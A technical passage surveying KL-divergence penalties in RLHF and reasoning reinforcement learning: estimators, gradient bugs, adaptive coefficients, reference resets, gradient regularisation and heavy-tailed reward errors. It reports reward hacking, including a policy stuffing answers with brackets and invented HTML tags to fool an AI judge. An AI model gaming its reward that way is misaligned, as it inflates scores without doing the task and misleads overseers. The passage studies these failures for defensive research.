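Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view is little help in choosing settings such as β. They also don't explain why, as Bai and colleagues observed, reward rises roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence, during RLHF. The tilt partly explains this. If proxy rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tilt raises their average by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√2 times d. But this linear relationship holds across the optimal policies for different values of β, and a single training run need not follow it.

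### Putting the penalty into the reward or the loss

Nobody can compute the tilt directly for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues instead trained their policy with PPO on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The subtracted term, averaged over the policy's responses, is β times the KL divergence. Because log-ratios add up over tokens, training code can apply the penalty token by token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the log-ratio is 1.61, and the penalty at β = 0.05 is 0.08 points. When the policy samples a token that is now less likely than it was under the reference model, the penalty is negative and slightly raises the reward.

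Training settles down because the modified reward changes as the policy moves. In the three-response example at β = 1, the good response has become 1.77 times as likely as before, so its penalty is 0.57. The overrated one is 13 times as likely, and its penalty is 2.57. The dull one has become less likely, which adds 0.43 to its reward. All three now have a modified reward of 0.43, which equals β · ln Z, so reinforcement learning no longer favours any of them.

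Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty for three purposes. It preserves randomness in the policy's output and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it also helped define the task, because labellers judged only how positive or descriptive a continuation was, and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method widely used for mathematics and code, draws several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Instead of including a penalty in the reward, it adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces by adjusting the model's parameters.

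### PPO's limit on each update

PPO and GRPO both contain a second restraint, which is easy to mistake for the KL penalty. He and colleagues write the two side by side in GRPO's objective. In simplified form, each step contributes

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The advantage A measures how much better a response did than its group's average. The ratio ρ is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the *previous* policy, which generated the sample. The clip function limits ρ to a narrow range. Once training has made a good response 1 + ε times as likely as before, making it even more likely does not increase the objective until a new batch of samples arrives.

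PPO's clipping limits the size of each step but not the total distance the policy can move. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can rise by a fifth per batch. After 37 batches, a token that began at one in a thousand could have a probability of 0.85 without leaving the permitted range in any batch. The KL penalty always measures distance from the reference model, so it grows as these changes add up.

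The step limit still restrains the policy somewhat. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes both this limit and stopping a run at a KL threshold as implicit KL regularisation, but doubts that the Bayesian result holds for either. Neither method gives the policy a fixed distribution to converge to.

### Estimating KL from samples

The penalty requires a KL estimate from a modest number of sampled responses. John Schulman of OpenAI set out three common formulas for this estimate in an informal note. Each uses the ratio u = π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x), where y is a response drawn from the policy.

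- K1 = −ln u
- K2 = ½ (ln u)²
- K3 = u − 1 − ln u

K1 is the plain log-ratio, which is correct on average but varies widely between responses. K2 is never negative and varies less, but its average is slightly wrong. K3 adds u − 1 to K1. Because u averages 1, this leaves K1's average unchanged, and it also cancels much of the noise.

The size of these effects depends on how far the policy has moved. The table below compares two policies on a prompt with two possible responses. The reference model gives the two responses equally often, while the policies have moved to 60/40 and 90/10. The spread is the standard deviation of a single sample's estimate.

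| Estimator | 60/40: average | 60/40: spread | 90/10: average | 90/10: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.0201 | 0.199 | 0.368 | 0.66 |
| K2 | 0.0199 | 0.004 | 0.285 | 0.34 |
| K3 | 0.0201 | 0.005 | 0.368 | 0.67 |

Near the reference model, K3 is about 36 times more precise than K1, and K2's bias is negligible. At 90/10, K3 is no more precise than K1, and K2 underestimates the divergence by more than a fifth. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports simulations with 100 possible responses. K2 had a lower error than K1 when there were few samples and a higher error when there were many, because averaging removes noise but not bias. K3 had a lower error than K1 in these simulations.

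### When a good estimate gives the wrong gradient

An accurate estimate of KL does not guarantee that training will reduce KL. Training adjusts the parameters using the *gradient*, the rate at which KL changes with each parameter. Changing the policy alters both the log-ratio of each response and how often each response comes up. Automatic differentiation captures only the first effect if developers put a KL estimate in the loss, and reinforcement learning captures only the second if they put it in the reward.

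For K1, the first effect averages to zero because probabilities add up to one, so every increase comes with an equal decrease elsewhere. K1 therefore works in the reward but only adds noise in the loss. The two-response example shows what happens with the other estimators. For the 90/10 policy, the table gives the average slope that training code would compute for KL with respect to the log-odds of the more common response. The true slope is 0.198, and a positive slope makes the penalty pull the policy back toward 50/50. The last column gives the outcome when Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained language models with four of these versions in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025).

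| Version | Computed slope | Outcome in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.198 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K2 in the loss | 0.198 | Not tested |
| K3 in the loss | 0.400 | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.202 | Partial or complete collapse |

Although K2 is a biased estimator of the KL, differentiating it gives the correct gradient. Putting K3 in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign, so the penalty drives the policy away from the reference model. Shah and colleagues saw collapses at every β they tried, and attribute them to high bias and variance. The reversed sign is plausibly part of that bias.

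GRPO popularised putting K3 in the loss. Tang and Munos prove that, for a single choice, its gradient is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the two distributions swapped. (They call this the reverse KL, while Shah and colleagues use that name for the usual direction.) The restraint comes entirely from the term u − 1, which was included only to reduce noise. Doubling that term would double the restraint without changing the average estimate, and removing it would remove the restraint. Tang and Munos therefore call code that differentiates KL estimates a bug, and trace the pattern to the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct and to GRPO's published pseudocode.

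Swapping the direction of the KL penalty changes the optimal policy, which then gives each response probability β · π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y)), with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example at β = 1, this policy gives the overrated response 62% of the probability, compared with 1.3% under the exponential tilt, and the gold reward is −1.09 instead of 0.50. The swapped penalty offers little protection against rare, overrated responses because a response that the reference model almost never gives adds little to the penalty, however common it becomes under the new policy.

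Tang and Munos describe another error, which is specific to text. Many programs compute a KL loss separately for each token and add up the gradients. This ignores how early tokens influence later ones. An ordinary first word can lead into passages that the reference model would rarely write, and a token-by-token loss does not penalise the first word for them. The full gradient weights each token by the log-ratios of that token and all later ones.

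### What the corrections changed

Correcting the gradient made little difference near the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, and the correct gradient and K3 in the loss reached about the same reward at each KL divergence. K1 in the loss led to the highest KL divergence for a given reward, whatever the value of β, as expected from a penalty that has no effect.

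The differences were large when the policy and the reference model started far apart. In another experiment, an 8-billion-parameter policy was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter reference model by minimising KL alone. Putting K3 in the loss barely reduced the divergence. The correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily, and the full sequence-level gradient reduced it faster.

Shah and colleagues also found that the correct version, K1 in the reward, improved accuracy. They trained two models on mathematics problems and compared it with K3 in the loss. With Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college questions in physics, chemistry and biology. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the relative gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

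Some of this gain may come from a weaker penalty rather than a more accurate one. Accuracy fell as β rose, and the same β restrains the policy by different amounts under the two versions. In the 90/10 example, K3 in the loss pulls twice as hard. The reward in these experiments also came from checking answers against known solutions, so they don't show whether a correct gradient would raise peak gold reward under a learned reward model.

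Large training runs often save time by generating responses with an outdated copy of the policy. None of the four versions that Shah and colleagues tested gives a correct gradient in that case. Even so, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept training stable on an arithmetic puzzle where runs without a KL term became unstable. Of the two, K1 in the reward again gave better results on mathematics.

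### Aiming for a KL target

Even with a correct gradient, a fixed β does not fix the distance. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let β adjust itself:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

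new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 10 nats, as it was for positive continuations (for descriptive ones it was 6). If the KL is 15 nats, the error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the KL is 9 nats, β falls by 1%. An update can raise β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

A KL target is easier to reuse with another reward model than a value of β. If every proxy score doubles, β must double to produce the same policy, but the target stays the same. In the three-response example, a target of 0.33 nats would produce the best policy at either scale. Developers would still need gold rewards to know that 0.33 was the right target.

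The controller can also react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) tested PPO with an adaptive coefficient starting at 0.05. The policy gained reward at first, then lost some of it midway through the run because it had moved so far that the penalty came to dominate the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a much larger KL divergence.

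Some developers also discard runs that drift too far despite the controller. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes a model trained to write in several styles at once, with an adaptive coefficient that started between 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers discarded every run that ended with a KL divergence above 20 because, in their experience, larger values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

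## Whether the penalty does more than stop training early, and who still uses it

A KL penalty makes training settle at some distance from the reference model. Developers can also reach that distance by training without a penalty and stopping partway, which is simpler and saves the memory that a copy of the reference model would take up. The penalty is worth using only if it produces a better policy at the same distance, or at least spares developers from choosing when to stop.

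### One gold curve for every β

In the best-known experiment, by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had an effect "akin to early stopping" and did not produce a better policy. They trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, using several values of β. Changing β had no measurable effect on the *gold-KL frontier*, the highest gold reward reached at each KL divergence. A larger β only made the gold reward level off sooner, at a value that the unpenalised run had also passed through.

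The proxy reward, however, did depend on β. At the same KL divergence, a penalised policy had a higher proxy reward than an unpenalised one but the same gold reward, so the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was wider. The two policies were therefore different, despite their equal gold rewards. A developer who could see only the proxy reward and the KL divergence would have concluded that the penalty was helping.

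The penalty can't be equivalent to early stopping for every reward model. If the proxy were nearly perfect, a higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence would also mean a higher gold reward, so the penalty would beat early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. They did not get the same result with some other settings, although they saw it again in other environments.

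PPO further complicates the comparison because it limits each update, which indirectly slows the policy's drift from the reference model. Even the runs without a KL penalty were therefore restrained, and this indirect restraint appeared to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did. Gao and colleagues say they do not know why.

### What the extra steps can do

The authors tentatively suggest that a policy trained with a penalty may exploit the proxy further because it takes more training steps. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A penalty slows that growth, so a penalised run takes many more steps to reach the same KL divergence.

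The earlier example with three responses shows how this could happen. The reference model gives a dull response 70% of the time, a good one 29.9% and an overrated one 0.1%, with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score, or *logit*, for each response, and training follows the gradient of the average proxy reward in very small steps. Each logit then changes at the rate

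π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − average reward)

The first factor is the response's probability, which matters because the policy learns from a response only when it produces it. At the start, the good response's logit rises at 0.299 × (1 − 0.302) = 0.209. The overrated response has three times the proxy reward, but its logit rises at only 0.001 × (3 − 0.302) = 0.0027, about 77 times more slowly. Unpenalised training therefore moves towards the good response long before it reaches the overrated one. The table compares an unpenalised run stopped early with a penalised run trained to its optimum at β = 0.5. Both end 0.87 nats from the reference model.

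| Run | Dull | Good | Overrated | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, trained to the end | 21.1% | 66.7% | 12.2% | 1.03 | 0.42 |
| No penalty, stopped early | 7.7% | 92.3% | 0.1% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The penalised run has a higher proxy reward and a lower gold reward than the unpenalised run. Partway through training, its gold reward was 0.76. By then the penalty had stopped the shift from dull to good responses at about 0.45 nats, and the only remaining change was that the overrated response slowly became more likely. That change caused the whole decline in gold reward from 0.76 to 0.42, and it took dozens of times more training than the unpenalised run needed to reach 0.87 nats.

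The difference would disappear if each update added a fixed multiple of each response's reward to its logit, regardless of how often the response comes up. After updates with a total weight of t, the policy would be proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(t · r(x, y)), which is exactly the exponential tilt for β = 1/t. Stopping early and penalising would then give the same policy at every KL divergence. Real training of a language model follows neither rule, because all responses share the same parameters and a change to one affects others. But the answer depends on the update rule even in a problem this small, which makes the paper's warning about hyperparameters plausible.

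### Moving the reference model during training

Some later experiments did find that the form of the restraint matters. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed KL penalty with *reference resets*, in which developers periodically replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy. The penalty then measures distance from that copy.

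The task was to summarise Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard and labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries to train the proxies. Ackermann and colleagues took the policies from two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and trained them with a variant of GRPO, resetting the reference every 200 steps. The table gives the share of test posts for which the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

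| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed KL penalty | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Runs with resets scored 8 to 16 points higher in three of the four cases, but resets made no real difference for the largest Qwen model. For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues also plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the original model. Runs with resets did better than runs with any fixed β they tried, so the gold-KL frontier did move in this experiment.

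The result is puzzling, because in theory a reset only weakens the penalty. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the first produces the reference model multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. Each later round multiplies by exp(r/β) again, so after i rounds the total factor is exp(i·r/β). A single run with a penalty of β/i and no resets has the same optimum. For example, six rounds at β = 0.3 have the same optimum as a single run at β = 0.05, a value Ackermann and colleagues had tried.

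They also tested a schedule that kept the original reference model but lowered the penalty to β/i in round i, so that each round had the same optimum as under resets. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as resets, so the route to the optimum, or how close training came to it, must have mattered. ProRL, a 2025 method for long runs of reasoning training, introduced the resets because the KL term would otherwise come to dominate the reward. The schedule would also have prevented this, so preventing it can't be the only reason resets help.

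### Steep peaks in the proxy reward

Ackermann and colleagues explain the advantage of resets by the shape of the proxy reward around the policy. Some high scores are fragile. For example, an AI judge might give a wrong answer full marks because of odd formatting, but withhold them if the formatting were slightly different. A policy that depends on such a quirk is on a steep, narrow peak, where small changes to its parameters greatly reduce its reward. A good answer should keep most of its score when its wording changes a little.

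The argument can be made precise. Take pairs of responses that are nearly the same, and suppose the true reward can differ by at most D within such a pair. If the proxy scores differ by more than K, where K is greater than D, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of the two. When a fraction P of the policy's pairs are of this kind, the proxy's average loss on preference pairs exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

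2 · (σ(K) − σ(D))² · P

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. With K = 3, D = 0.5 and one pair in ten affected, the excess is at least 0.022. That is modest beside the 0.693 that guessing would give, but it is only a lower bound.

To test whether steepness accompanies error, Ackermann and colleagues followed a Pythia 1B run with resets. They measured steepness by perturbing the policy's parameters in 32 random ways and recording the largest drop in proxy reward. They measured the proxy's error by having the gold model label fresh pairs from the current policy. After each reset, the proxy reward climbed quickly and the gradient became large. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and steepness and error declined with it. By this account, resets help because each round lasts long enough for the policy to reach a region where the proxy reward is flatter,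 and the next round starts from there with a more accurate proxy. More steps per round gave better results, but 400 steps per round took too much computing time.

*Gradient regularisation* aims at flat ground directly. It removes the KL penalty and instead subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient:

average proxy reward − γ · ‖gradient of the average proxy reward‖²

The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, so this term has no effect there. It acts on the slopes, which are steeper around a narrow peak, and so steers training towards broad peaks. Computing the term's gradient exactly would take a lot of computation. Ackermann and colleagues approximate it by computing the ordinary gradient, moving the parameters a tiny distance along it, computing the gradient again on the same responses, and dividing the difference between the two gradients by the distance moved. In their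 mathematics runs, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

### With early stopping already in place

In their next experiment, Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, so it bears directly on whether the penalty adds anything to early stopping. They trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preferences for training the reward models and judged the finished policies against reference answers. The table gives the policies' win rates.

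| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Even when both could stop at their best point, runs with the penalty did 4 to 9 points better than unregularised runs at every size, which suggests that the penalty does more than stop training early. Gradient regularisation produced a larger gain. Resets, which were very effective on summaries, did no better than the plain penalty overall.

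A difference in training setup could plausibly reconcile these results with those of Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs still had PPO's limit on each update, which they suspected of reducing over-optimisation. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of responses, so the policy had not yet moved from the version that generated the batch, and such a limit would have had no effect. Their unregularised runs were therefore less restrained, which left more for an explicit penalty to prevent. Neither group ran the comparison that would test this explanation.

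The size of gradient regularisation's lead is also uncertain. Ackermann and colleagues put the KL penalty in the loss, using the standard code from the TRL library. Tang and Munos call the gradient this produces a bug, so a corrected penalty might have done better. At 3 billion parameters, Ackermann and colleagues tried only two values of β and one of γ. At 1.5 billion, they repeated the whole pipeline with three reward models. Gradient regularisation did clearly better with the weaker ones, but resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

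Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory also has gaps. Their proof assumes that responses vary continuously, whereas text consists of separate tokens. It also assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards, but in mathematics changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. Most importantly, it covers only errors where the proxy reward is steep. If the proxy wrongly gives high scores across a broad region, gradient regularisation could lead the policy into it, and the small gradient there could be mistaken for a sign that the scores were accurate. The researchers know of no such proxy, but one with a steady bias towards longer answers seems a candidate. Their experiments with reward models would probably not have revealed this problem, since they limited responses to 106 tokens.

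### Checked answers and AI judges

Whether a KL penalty helps also depends on the source of the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using either a rule or an AI judge to decide whether an answer was correct. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, had access to the correct solution and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

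| Method | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, AI judge | 1.5B, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the smaller model did 8 points worse when the penalty was applied, and the larger one did about the same. With the judge, the penalty prevented the larger model from collapsing; without regularisation, that model ended far below its starting accuracy. In the equivalent unregularised run with the smaller model, the judge's scores rose sharply even though it had been given the correct solution, while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy was filling its answers with extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

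The figures for the penalty come from one untuned setting, β = 0.05, carried over from the experiments with reward models. Ackermann and colleagues tried two learning rates for the unregularised runs and for gradient regularisation, but don't mention doing the same for the penalty. A smaller β might have harmed the 0.5B model less, but the difference between 1.9% and 55.5% is much too large to be due to tuning.

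Even the rule was an imperfect measure of accuracy, since a correct answer earned up to 2 points while the right format could earn up to 3. The unregularised 0.5B model optimised for the format points, which somewhat reduced its accuracy, and gradient regularisation lessened this problem. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the unregularised 1.5B model kept improving after step 250 only on the easiest fifth of the questions. On the hardest fifth, its accuracy fell from 15.2% to 14.3%, whereas with gradient regularisation it rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues regard this as another form of reward hacking, but the differences are small, and ordinary overfitting to the training problems could produce the same pattern.

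### A small penalty with several reward models

A more accurate proxy should need a smaller penalty, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reported evidence of this in 2023. Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then combined their scores. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest of the five scores. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes their average and subtracts a multiple of their variance.

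Suppose four of the models give a response 1 point and the fifth gives it 6. Its average is 2, so averaging ranks it above a response that all five score at 1.5. Both conservative rules reverse that ranking, because the first response's lowest score is 1, and its average minus half the variance of 4 is 0. The policy therefore gains nothing by exploiting one model's error.

Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO for 3,000 steps, with a quarter of the comparison labels deliberately wrong. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation required a penalty of 0.2, and the final gold reward was significantly lower.

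That difference suggests that the penalty is blunt by itself. It keeps the policy away from responses that one reward model overrates, but only by holding back every other change too. The ensemble removes many of those errors, so a light penalty is then enough. However, the five models shared training data and a pretrained starting point, so they probably shared some errors, and an error common to all five raises even the lowest of their scores.

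### Dropping the penalty for checkable answers

Early RLHF systems usually used a small KL penalty. InstructGPT got its best human ratings with a penalty coefficient β between 0.01 and 0.02. Its developers also mixed in pretraining text during reinforcement learning, which Ackermann and colleagues describe as a way to preserve performance on standard language benchmarks.

In 2025, many developers who trained models to reason with verifiable rewards, such as a match with a known answer, left out the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, explains that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning may have to move very far, so the system's developers saw no need for the penalty. They also avoided a learned reward model, because policies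 exploit such models, and gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

DAPO, which drops the KL penalty, reached 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for a basic version of GRPO. Its developers attribute parts of this gain to each of several other changes, such as discarding problems that the policy always or never solves. They report no run that isolates the KL term, so the gain is not evidence that dropping the penalty helped.

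Better evidence comes from two comparisons described in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. Open-Reasoner-Zero's developers found that the penalty was unnecessary and significantly restricted the growth in response length. Skywork-OR1's developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the penalty. With it, the KL divergence quickly fell towards zero and accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving, so they removed it. The survey also lists Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the projects that did well without a penalty, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL among those that reported substantial gains with one. This kind of training evidently doesn't require a KL penalty, though the penalty doesn't always prevent progress.

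Larger projects later removed the penalty too, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, according to Ackermann and colleagues. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes an open model with 355 billion parameters from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. Some teams drop the penalty for purely practical reasons. The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, had two H100 GPUs, which didn't have enough memory for both the policy and a reference model.

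### How far a policy drifts without a penalty

Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point even without a penalty, which makes dropping the penalty less risky. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate fixed examples. Both can reach similar performance on a new task, but reinforcement learning preserved the model's earlier abilities much better. How much a model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. The paper concludes that, among the many policies that solve a task, reinforcement learning tends to find those with the smallest KL divergence from the original model.

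Suppose, for example, that the original model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, a different correct answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. A policy that gives only correct answers can split its probability between the two in any way. The split closest to the original is 80% on the first answer and 20% on the second, at a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Fine-tuning only on examples of the second answer would move the model towards giving that answer every time, at ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Reinforcement learning tends to stay closer to 0.69 nats because it learns from the policy's own responses, in which the first answer is more common.

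Other experiments support the view that training on the policy's own responses limits forgetting more than the penalty does. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting to this *on-policy* data rather than to algorithmic choices such as a KL term. Supervised fine-tuning also caused substantially less forgetting when the current model generated new examples for each pass through the data. Examples generated only once, by the initial model, were not enough. In his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert similarly contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which each step pulls the model towards a fixed target regardless of what it currently produces.

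This is consistent with the claim in *DAPO* that reasoning models move far from the original model, because even the nearest solution can be distant if the original model almost never solves the task. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the KL divergence of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model grew gradually throughout reinforcement learning, while its rewards for mathematics kept improving.

The tendency also doesn't offer much protection against a flawed reward model. Once a policy answers every problem correctly, moving further can't increase a verifiable reward, but a learned reward model nearly always gives some response further away a higher score. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, most PPO runs stayed below 150 nats but some went beyond, and optimising single reward models without a penalty led to over-optimisation.

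### Why some developers keep it

Developers who keep the penalty for verifiable rewards mostly do so for stability. Ackermann and colleagues name Kimi K2, a large open model, as an example. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the penalty for only part of training a trillion-parameter model. In the first stage, they trained directly from a pretrained model that rarely reasoned step by step, so their algorithm had to amplify tokens that were very unlikely at first. This also amplified small numerical differences between the software that generated responses and the software that updated the model, and a KL penalty helped keep the run stable. They then fine-tuned the original model on the shortest correct solutions from that stage, which gave them a better and steadier starting point for the next one. They removed the penalty for that next stage because it would have restricted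 exploration.

A penalty can also stabilise training without a fixed reference model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains some models from scratch, so they have no pretrained model to stay close to. Its GRPO runs penalise divergence from the recent policy that generated the current batch, with a coefficient of 0.04. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed when reward was rare and came only at the end of a task, and its error rose during training. The penalty prevents abrupt changes while the algorithm reuses a batch, but like PPO's limit on each update, it doesn't limit how far the policy can move in total.

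In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent tasks and general assistance in one stage of reinforcement learning, with rule-based rewards for the first two and an AI judge with rubrics for the third. It kept the KL penalty but found that different domains benefit from different strengths. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none at all could work better.

DeepSeek's developers also corrected the KL estimator. GRPO usually puts the K3 estimate in the loss, where its gradient omits the effect of policy changes on how often each response is sampled. They multiply K3 by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Differentiating this ratio supplies the missing part of the gradient. In the earlier 90/10 example, the slope was 0.400 with K3 in the loss and −0.202 with K3 in the reward. These add up to the true slope,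 0.198.

The correction matters most for tokens that have become much less likely under the policy than under the reference model. If a token is a thousand times less likely, the uncorrected loss pushes its probability back up with a weight of 999, while the corrected weight just after the policy has generated a batch is ln 1,000, or 6.9. DeepSeek's developers say the huge weights made updates noisy, which gradually degraded the quality of the samples and made training unstable. Some of the instability and lost performance that other teams attributed to the KL penalty may therefore have come from how they computed it.

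## Why a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small loss of true reward

A KL penalty can allow a large loss of true reward even when it is computed correctly. KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so it can be small while the probabilities of a few responses change greatly.

### The cost of making a rare response common

Take a set of responses that the reference model gives with total probability ε, and suppose a policy gives them with probability m. The cheapest way to get there is to multiply the probability of every response in the set by m/ε and that of every other response by (1 − m)/(1 − ε). Averaging the logarithms of these two factors, with the policy's own probabilities as weights, gives

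KL = m · ln(m/ε) + (1 − m) · ln((1 − m)/(1 − ε))

The table shows the result in nats for two sets, with starting probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million.

| Probability under the policy | KL from one in a thousand | KL from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.082 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 13% | 0.51 | 1.41 |
| 50% | 2.76 | 6.21 |
| 96% | 6.46 | 13.1 |

A KL divergence of about half a nat is enough to raise a one-in-a-thousand behaviour to 13%, and about 6.5 nats is enough to raise it to 96%. Greater rarity adds little protection, because the behaviour's probability under the reference model, ε, appears only inside a logarithm. At half a nat, a one-in-a-million behaviour can still reach 5%. Many of the policies in the experiments described so far moved much further than half a nat from the reference model. At 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference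 model does once in 22,000 responses.

The formula also doesn't account for how bad the responses are. If the gold reward always lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the fall in its average to √(KL/2). At a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, this bound allows a loss of half the range. If the gold reward has no lower limit, any KL divergence above zero allows an unlimited loss, because the rare responses could be arbitrarily bad.

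### Errors with heavy tails

Whether a policy can exploit the proxy reward with only a small KL divergence depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error, and distinguish between heavy-tailed and light-tailed distributions. Let T(x) be the probability of a value above x. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if, for every positive s, e^(sx) · T(x) grows without limit as x increases, which means that T falls more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise the distribution is *light-tailed*. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while a power law such as T(x) = 1/x³ is heavy-tailed.

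Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite average. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy then has an average proxy reward as high as you like at a KL divergence as small as you like. To construct it, pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t. These responses score more than t each, so together they add about c points or more to the average. The KL divergence is roughly

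(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / T(t)]

As t increases, the first factor shrinks in proportion to 1/t. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product approaches zero. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows as fast as t, so the product approaches a positive value. The table shows both cases for c = 10, so every policy in it gains about 10 points or more.

| Threshold t | New probability of scoring above t | KL if T(t) = 1/t³ | KL if T(t) = e^(−t) |
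|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

This gain does not extend to a light-tailed gold reward, whose average must return to the reference model's level, or below, as the KL divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call the outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although they prove only that such a policy is no better than the reference model. The proof requires the gold reward to be light-tailed, but it doesn't require the error to be independent of quality. According to a forum post on the same result, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a heavy-tailed gold reward could even fall to minus infinity.

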